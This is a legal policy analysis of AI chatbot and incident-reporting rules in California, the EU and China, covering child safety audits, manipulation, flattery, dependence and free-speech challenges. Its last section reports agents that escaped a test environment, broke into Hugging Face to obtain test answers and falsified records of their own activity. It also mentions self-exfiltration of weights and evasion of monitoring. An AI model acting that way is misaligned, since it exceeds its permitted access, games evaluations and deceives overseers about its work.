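The audit assesses the internal controls, processes and systems an operator needs to comply with the law. Like the Illinois audit, it checks compliance, but against a statute instead of the company's own framework, so an operator can't make the audit easier by promising less. If the law requires notifications to be off by default and they are on, the auditor must report the deviation.

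The audit is weaker at checking what the chatbot writes. Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old girl every night that nobody else understands her, and she stops seeing her friends. The law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child. The auditor might find a written policy against such claims, a test that the chatbot passed 98% of the time, and employees who followed the policy. The report could describe all of this accurately without mentioning the girl. The law entitles auditors to the documentation they reasonably need, but it doesn't mention access to the chatbot itself or require auditors to run their own tests.

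### AB 1405 and the auditors' independence

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on September 9. California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1, so AB 1405 was not yet in force in early December but should take effect by the deadline, which would trigger the second version.

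The difference matters because the second version omits the rules on auditors' independence and the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury, although the official summary of Adam's Law still mentions such a signature. Instead, under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not have interests that would impair its independence, evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The auditor must disclose the limits of the audit in its report, including any evidence it could not get, and sign a statement that it followed AB 1405, though not under penalty of perjury.

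These rules apply to registered auditors, but auditors don't have to register until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first child safety audits. Unless the state opens the register early, an operator could finish its first audit in 2028 with an auditor the rules don't cover. The only safeguard left in Adam's Law would be its definition of an audit, which requires an "independent third-party auditor" but doesn't define "independent."

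AB 1405 may ease the shortage of auditors because it lets licensed accountants meet its reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards. California's accountants had argued that their profession already covered this kind of work. But while accountants know how to test a company's controls, far fewer of them know how to test a chatbot for emotional manipulation.

### Complaints, known injuries and penalties

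From July 2027, every operator that admits children must give the public a way to report incidents involving a risk to child safety. By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must open a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots.

Both channels depend on someone noticing the harm and deciding to complain. If the 15-year-old's mother reports the conversations to the operator, the law doesn't expressly require the operator to investigate, reply, count the complaint or forward it to the state. She would have to complain to the attorney general herself. Legislators dropped a clause from an earlier draft that would have let her read summaries of other people's reports to the same operator. Those summaries might have helped her judge whether her daughter's case was unusual.

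The attorney general will regularly receive information about operators' compliance, but an operator doesn't have to tell the state even if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable and if it hasn't already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The yearly reports required by SB 243, California's earlier chatbot law, cover operators' referrals to crisis services and their protocols on suicidal thoughts, not individual cases.

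The preserved conversations will be most useful in court. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 2,000 children, the penalty could reach $10 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and rules on what the chatbot writes. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue under this law over a skipped risk assessment or audit, or over the lack of a complaint channel.

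Replacing SB 243 with Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in protections for children. Adam's Law deletes the earlier law's special rules for them, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. Those rules apparently end on January 1, 2027, but their replacements don't start until July.

### From AB 1064 to the final bill

In 2025 California's legislators passed a tougher bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom vetoed it that October, warning that it might unintentionally ban children from using these products altogether. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model will never produce a certain kind of reply. Adam's Law requires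 reasonable measures to prevent such replies, so a single bad reply doesn't automatically violate it.

Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups attacked the measure's content and a company's role in writing its own rules. Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". The two sponsors put the measure on hold, and legislators based SB 1119 and its twin, AB 2023, on its framework. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition letter, welcomed the return to the legislature but opposed the bill unless it was amended, which legislators then did several times.

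| Subject | Earlier drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit | Every year; report to the attorney general | Every two years; summary to the attorney general |
| State's public report | Every year | None |
| Researchers' access to audit data | Yes, anonymised and aggregated | None |
| Notifications to children | Off at night and in school hours | Off at all hours |
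| Flattery | "Excessively sycophantic" replies | Excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not listed |

The state's public report would have included a summary of every audit, compliance rates and advice for parents. The Senate Appropriations Committee had no objective figure for the number of operators in California, though it cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in use worldwide. Without the state's report, a parent comparing two chatbots will have to rely on the companies' own summaries.

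Legislators also briefly considered a general duty of care, which would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor. The amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) suggest that legislators added this duty on August 17 and removed it on August 28, three days before the Assembly passed the bill. The duty would have covered harms outside the listed rules, but it would have been open to the vagueness objection that succeeded against the Design Code.

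According to *AB 2023*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the twin bill, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that the bill did not go far enough. On SB 1119, the institute wanted to add a rule from a New York bill. If a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-destructive and the child did it, courts would presume that the chatbot had caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff worried that this might seem to favour one side, and the final law omits it. Advocates had more success in seeking a ban on simulated intimacy. The law forbids romance and claims of a special bond, though a chatbot may still act as a child's friend.

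### Design, words and data

No court has ruled on Adam's Law, so the last column of this table is analysis, based on rulings about other laws.

| Duty towards children | Concerns | Exposure to a free-speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default | Design | Fairly low; resembles a privacy rule |
| Notifications off by default | Design | Moderate; other kinds of app can still send them |
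| One hour per session and two hours a day by default | Design | Moderate to high; limits lawful conversation on every subject |
| No obscene or sexual abuse material | Words and images | Low; mostly unprotected already |
| No encouragement of self-harm, drug use or violence | Words | Moderate; content-based, but with a very strong interest |
| No claims to be human or sentient | Words | Moderate; the first is false, the second more contested |
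| No romance, or encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | Words | High; content-based and covers much lawful speech |
| No disproportionate flattery | Words | Very high; also vague and possibly viewpoint-based |
| No sale of children's data, or advertising based on what they confide | Data | Fairly low; the advertising rule faces intermediate scrutiny |
| Regular notices that the chatbot is AI | Company's own speech | Low; factual |
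| Risk assessment and child safety policy | Company's own speech | Moderate to high; requires opinions about harm |
| Summaries of the audit | Company's own speech | Low to moderate; mostly facts about compliance |

The design rules are not entirely content-neutral. Operators may switch memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add safeguards, such as stopping the chatbot from bringing up earlier conversations on risky topics, and someone has to decide which topics are risky. The time limits have a different weakness. Only a parent can change the defaults, so a 17-year-old without a linked parent account can't get a third hour. TechNet, a trade group, had warned that limits designed for companion apps would also restrict general assistants that teenagers use for schoolwork.

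The flattery rule became harder to defend as legislators revised it. Earlier drafts defined sycophancy as validating users' preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". An investigator could have looked for evidence of that purpose in training records and product targets. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. Legislators removed the reference to engagement, but the new wording is hardly more specific. A prosecutor can now enforce the rule only by judging the replies themselves.

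Courts don't automatically accept weaker speech protection for children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because the state could not create a new category of unprotected speech just for minors. If courts decide that chatbot output isn't protected speech, rules on what chatbots say will be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. That decision wouldn't do the same for the risk assessment requirement, because people at the company write the assessment.

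### What the legislature's lawyers left out

Three committees considered the bill's free-speech problems, but none discussed the parts most open to challenge in any detail. The Senate Judiciary Committee concentrated on notices and advertising. It approved both, reasoning that the advertising limits were clear prohibitions and so avoided the Design Code's vagueness. The Assembly Judiciary Committee considered only compelled notices and disclosures, which it expected to pass *Zauderer* review. That is probably right for a reminder that a chatbot is AI.

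The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went furthest, asking in its July analysis whether AI output is speech at all. It relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which she suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes choices that no person directed. The committee's staff adopted law professor Cass Sunstein's view that the government can stop an AI system that is "operating on its own". But a company that writes a romantic character and trains a model to play it has directed the output to a considerable extent.

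The staff added that the bill generally covers abhorrent content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. That description fits sexual abuse material and perhaps encouragement of suicide, but not flattery. An uncle doesn't break the law by praising his niece's drawing too warmly or telling her that he understands her better than anyone.

None of the three analyses addressed whether the state can make a company assess its own product's harm to children. The Ninth Circuit had blocked a similar requirement in the Design Code in 2024 because it made businesses give opinions on that harm. The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed the Design Code's impact assessments among the provisions that courts had blocked, but didn't compare them with the assessments in SB 1119.

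California has some good answers. The assessment under Adam's Law covers injuries rather than exposure to "harmful content", and operators don't have to give it to the state. The state could also argue that the assessment is incidental to rules on conduct, such as the default settings, a kind of argument the Ninth Circuit has accepted in principle. But a companion chatbot mostly harms a child through what it writes, so an honest assessment would have to judge its words.

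As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over Adam's Law. NetChoice has challenged a different Californian law, which requires mental health warnings on social media. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice argues that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A company could make the same argument against the child safety policy, though it would be less convincing against a plain notice that a chatbot is AI. The flattery rule may be easier to challenge on its face, because it raises the same problem for every operator. Under Adam's Law, if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive, so California could lose the flattery rule and keep the audits.

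## European and Chinese rules on manipulation and dependence

California's rule against flattering children may fail in court because it regulates what a chatbot writes. European and Chinese regulators don't face that problem in the same form. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression, and companies can challenge regulators in court. But EU judges mostly ask whether a restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and they don't presume that a content-based rule is invalid. Chinese courts have no power to strike down a law because it restricts speech.

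### Systemic risks in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The article groups these risks under four headings:

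- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

Article 34 doesn't mention addiction. The act refers to it only in its preamble, which says that these risks may come from interface design that stimulates "behavioural addictions". IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* notes that the act does not directly ban addictive design. Instead, Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's Design Code reports because they made companies give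 opinions about harm to children, and Article 34 requires the same kind of opinion about harm to everyone.

Article 37 adds an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The company must later publish the audit report and its own risk assessment, though it may redact confidential material. The auditor must judge whether the company assessed its risks diligently and whether its safeguards work. This goes well beyond the Illinois check on whether a developer followed its own framework.

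### The TikTok cases

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest services. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through endless scrolling, automatic playback, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for instance by gradually disabling endless scrolling and introducing effective breaks.

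To win, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that TikTok's design injured any particular teenager, whereas the young woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles had to persuade a jury that the apps had harmed her. The European test is easier to meet when the evidence linking design to injury is weak, but for the same reason a final decision against TikTok would be little evidence of how many people its design hurts.

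In July the Commission issued a second preliminary finding against TikTok, about protections for minors' accounts. A third, on November 6, concerned the "For You" feed. The more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants recommendations to depend on what users say they want, and less on signals such as how long they watch. Officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also makes the results hard for outside researchers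 to check.

American courts would probably be more sceptical of the November case than the February one, because a duty to break up long runs of sad videos requires someone to decide which videos are sad, while a limit on endless scrolling can apply whatever the videos contain. Officials told journalists that the November case was not about removing content, and that they had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. An American judge would treat the videos' legality as a reason to protect them more.

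TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission has also made a preliminary finding about addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. In 2024, TikTok settled an earlier case by agreeing to withdraw a scheme in the EU that gave TikTok Lite users points for watching videos. The Commission had objected that TikTok launched the scheme without first assessing the risk of addiction.

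The outside audits seem to have played little part in the February case. TikTok has been required to undergo them since 2023, but the Commission lists TikTok's risk assessments, internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts as its evidence, and does not mention audit reports.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. It was the first generative AI service in the act's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they were not yet binding in early December.

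The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search the web, but much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of ordinary chat, because Article 34 covers a service's "related systems". If that argument fails, OpenAI would have to study how ChatGPT ranks news sources but perhaps not how it affects people who confide in it every night. The designation also lets approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, which could help settle some open questions about dependence.

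In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is built into X. X was already a designated platform. Standalone companion apps with fewer than 45 million EU users don't have to undergo the risk assessment or the audit, however intense the relationships they encourage. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that platforms open to minors have a separate duty to protect them, unless the platforms are very small businesses. But a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit the Digital Services Act's definition of a platform well, because a platform spreads users' information to the public.

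### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems of any size. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and as a result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

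The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm, because it covers techniques whose "objective" or "effect" is to distort behaviour. The act's preamble also includes harm that accumulates over time. Both points help a regulator dealing with a chatbot that learned clingy or flattering behaviour from users' ratings. But the ban also uses the word "purposefully", so the company could argue that nobody chose the technique.

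The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the effects that researchers have measured. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that users of friendlier chatbots were sadder to say goodbye, which a regulator could hardly call significant harm. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls the act's safeguards on manipulation and dependence "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). The safeguards are narrow, but a ban with such large fines probably should be, since a looser one might cover any persuasive advertisement.

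### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

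The code requires signatories to assess every such model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

A developer first describes how the harm could happen. For example, a campaign might use the model to hold a tailored conversation with each of a million voters. The developer then tests the model, perhaps by comparing how many volunteers change their minds after talking to it and after reading a leaflet. Next, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards if necessary. Before release, it sends a report to the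 EU's AI Office. The code normally also requires outside evaluators to test the model.

The definition concerns influence over many people or powerful ones, so it doesn't fit a chatbot that makes a few thousand lonely people dependent on it. Nobody in that case is pursuing a strategy to change what a population believes. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and a developer could decide that widespread dependence is one of them, but the code doesn't require it to. The duties fall on the model's developer, so a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model usually has none. The AI Act's separate duty to report serious incidents applies only after harm has occurred.

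### Software as a product, and psychological injury

A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, while American judges still disagree about whether software is a product. According to the preamble, the definition covers AI systems whether people install them or use them online. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive, which this one replaces, covered software, and the 1985 directive still governs products already on the market.

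The directive allows claims for death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The preamble describes this as damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A user diagnosed with depression after months with a companion bot could therefore claim if the bot was defective and caused the illness, but feeling dependent on the bot would not be enough.

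The claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the needs of the group it is meant for. A judge can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

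But European courts will have to separate the product from its content, much as Judge Conway did in Florida. The directive's preamble says information is not a product, so liability does not extend to the contents of an e-book or media file. The EU's top court took a similar view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

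If the hypothetical woman with diabetes lived in Vienna and her assistant app came out in 2027, the app's maker would compare the false claim about insulin to the advice about horseradish. Her lawyers would answer that a newspaper prints text someone else wrote, whereas this software produced the reply itself, and the maker's training made such a reply more likely. Her argument seems stronger, because the product's function is to produce replies. Including chatbots in the definition of a product would achieve very little if the information exclusion covered every word they generate.

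### China's rules on human-like AI

China has rules specifically for AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and four other bodies published them on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on July 15. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research (Xinhua, 2026). The definition depends on what a service does, regardless of how many users it has, so it covers the small companion apps that the EU's risk assessments miss.

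Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their personal data. The draft that regulators released in December 2025 gave more detail on how this would work. A provider would have had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. On reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, it would have had to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial regulator. The assessment would have covered how long people used the service and how it handled high-risk users, which are also sensible things for an auditor to check.

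The same rules serve political control. Their stated purposes include safeguarding national security, according to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes the draft's ban on content that endangered national security or involved illegal religious activities, as well as obscenity, gambling and violence. China's general rules on generative AI have required providers to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. A 2024 technical standard introduced a test for such demands, requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

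Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy from controlling content toward preventing psychological harm. Controlling content remains a goal. A provider has to monitor intimate conversations to notice that a user is in distress, and it can use the same monitoring to find forbidden opinions. A woman mourning a son killed in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown might need the kind of support the rules require, but her companion bot could hardly discuss how he died.

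### A bot that pleads with users to stay

Suppose a man says goodnight to a companion bot, and it begs him not to leave it alone. Experiments with farewell messages suggest that such a plea might keep him talking for a minute or so. The table compares how the different rules would treat the plea. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on such a case, so the last column is analysis.

| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Would it cover the plea? |
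|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | In force | Only as part of a wider risk, on a designated service |
| AI Act's manipulation ban | In force | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | No |
| EU law on unfair commercial practices | In force | Possibly, as undue influence |
| EU product liability directive | Applies to products released after December 9 | Only after a medically recognised injury |
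| Proposed EU KIDS Act | Not law | Probably, if the user is a minor |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Probably, for any user |
| California's Adam's Law | Duties start in July 2027 | Partly, and only for children |

Consumer law may be the EU law in force that best fits an adult user's case, although it was not written with chatbots in mind. It forbids companies to use undue influence to affect consumers' commercial decisions, and the Commission's guidance counts staying on a service as such a decision. A chatbot's single plea to stay is a weak basis for a case under the AI Act, but the accumulated harm might be enough if the bot pleaded every night with a depressed man who had stopped sleeping.

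The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require makers of chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) suggests that ordinary use may start to become reliance where, for example, a bot acts upset when a child leaves. He also points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce this behaviour. Like Adam's Law, the KIDS Act would restrict memory by default, with an exception for safety, so that a chatbot could remember that a child had talked about suicide the night before.

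The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a switch is easy to design for endless scrolling but harder to design for a chatbot's pleading, which may come from the model's training.

China's draft addressed the chatbot's plea to stay most directly. It told providers of emotional companionship not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to end it with a button or keyword. An inspector could test that by saying goodbye to the chatbot. American officials could run the same test, but a law against pleading would single out certain messages. A court that treated chatbot output as protected speech would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny.

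### Pressure on lawful speech

Daphne Keller objects to American design laws because duties to reduce risk can become a way to suppress lawful speech. Her objection applies with more force to Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. The act doesn't define "civic discourse", and a platform that fears a fine of 6% of its turnover has a reason to guess what officials would dislike. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for enforcing the act, wrote to Musk to remind him of X's duties under it and warn about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said that its president had not approved the letter. In July 2025, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee called the act a "foreign censorship threat".

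Defenders of the act can point to several safeguards. Article 34 lists harm to free expression as a systemic risk, so platforms must also assess whether they remove too much. Article 35 requires companies to pay particular attention to fundamental rights when they choose how to reduce risks. The act forbids any general obligation to monitor what users post. Users can appeal against removals, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for anything users had posted.

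These protections are real, but most only help once somebody knows about a restriction and objects to it. The Commission also both investigates and decides cases, so a company gets no independent ruling until its case reaches a court. A company may prefer to comply quietly, in which case no judge considers the speech.

The November case against TikTok shows that the safeguards are weakest when a platform changes its feed for everyone. If TikTok deletes or demotes a teenager's video about her depression for breaking its rules, it must tell her why, and she can appeal. But if TikTok limits how many videos about depression anyone sees in a row, her video may reach fewer people even though it broke no rule, and TikTok has no decision to explain to her. The change might protect a vulnerable viewer, but it might also hide her video from someone it would have comforted, without either of them knowing.

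## Harm from what an AI system does

An investigator needs only the pharmacy's records to find out whether an assistant app cancelled a diabetic woman's insulin delivery, because a cancellation happens outside the conversation and leaves a trace that doesn't depend on what the app wrote. By contrast, someone has to watch the videos TikTok recommends to a teenager to decide whether too many of them are sad.

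For developers of the most capable models, four kinds of event matter most. The first is unauthorised intrusion, where a system enters a computer it has no permission to use. The second is evasion of controls, where a system gets around its developer's limits or monitoring. The third is theft of model weights, where someone copies the numbers that make up a trained model and can then run it without the developer's safeguards. The thief may be a spy, an employee or the model itself. The fourth is disruption of infrastructure, which interrupts a service that many people depend on, such as electricity.

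A company can report these events without judging any message. It would state when its agent entered another company's network, what the agent changed, and when someone stopped it. The Ninth Circuit let California demand similar facts about companies' own emissions. Investigators may still have to read some messages, for instance if an agent got a password by emailing an employee, but they would read that email as evidence of what the agent did and would not have to classify anyone's opinions.

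Legislators can lose this advantage by adding conditions that no log can settle.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues reproduce the law's four-part definition.

| Event | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
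| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results, on the scale of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it |

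The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

The further conditions exclude most of what the first column seems to cover. If a foreign government copied the weights of a company's best model and kept quiet about it, the company would not have to report the theft, because nobody had been hurt. The theft could still do great damage later, and the company could not get the weights back. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators narrowed a broader duty to report hacking so that it applied only in cases of physical harm.

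New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Illinois also allows 72 hours and uses essentially the same definition, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's original bill also required reports of some events that only had the potential to cause serious harm, but the amended version does not. Officials will learn of incidents sooner under the shorter deadline, but developers will still have to report only the same narrow set of events.

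### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, sets a reporting deadline for each.

| Result | Deadline under Article 73 |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to someone's health | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
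| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no fixed number of days.

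The European definition is much broader than California's on injuries, since it covers serious harm to one person's health even if the AI system contributed only indirectly. The diabetic woman's hospital admission would count if her app or its underlying model fell under one of the two articles. The definition is narrow on infrastructure, because disruption must be irreversible, which would exclude a power cut that engineers repaired in an afternoon. It also doesn't mention computer intrusion.

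### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents took part in the wider episode and about 700 in the attack. Some falsified records of their own activity, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nothing on the public record indicates that anyone was physically injured.

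The first three parts of California's definition don't fit these facts. The agents broke into another company, which is different from someone stealing OpenAI's weights. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no death or bodily injury followed. The damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe.

The clause on deception comes closest to covering this incident, because the agents falsified records that their developer, OpenAI, relied on. The clause's exception for evaluations doesn't apply, since it covers only those designed to elicit deception and this one tested hacking. It is harder to settle whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked a company while concealing what they were doing. A developer could answer that cheating on a test doesn't make mass death more likely. Both readings are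 defensible, and the developer is the first to decide which one applies.

State officials sided with the narrower reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair description of the law, but this incident was unusual because the company's own runaway agents carried out the attack.

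SB 53 may also not have applied, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack passed that threshold. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises this problem and also applies the EU definition of a reportable incident to the case. Nobody died or fell ill, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and there was no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is serious harm to property, but in rules on AI systems "property" appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the AI Act therefore did not require a report either.

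OpenAI told the AI Office anyway. It also let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but they could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about the agents but much less about the company. A legal duty to report would not have fixed this by itself. LawAI points out that a developer reporting under SB 53 has to give only a few basic facts and a brief account of what happened, and that the law doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation.

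### The European Commission's wider reading

The European Commission has tried to close the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines for general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording and gives signatories five days to file a first report on such a breach.

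This wording does not clearly cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI argues that it covers both. One of the Commission's examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the guidelines already include a case where the model carries out the attack. The code also requires developers to guard against cyber offences by their models. It would be odd if developers had to assess the risk of such an offence beforehand but did not have to report one that occurred.

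The wider reading fits the law's purpose, but it isn't binding. The guidelines only explain how the Commission intends to enforce the act, and the code is voluntary. Only the EU's courts can settle what the act means, and they might hold that the Commission has added a fifth result to the act's list of four. Companies still have good reason to follow the guidelines, because only the Commission enforces these rules.

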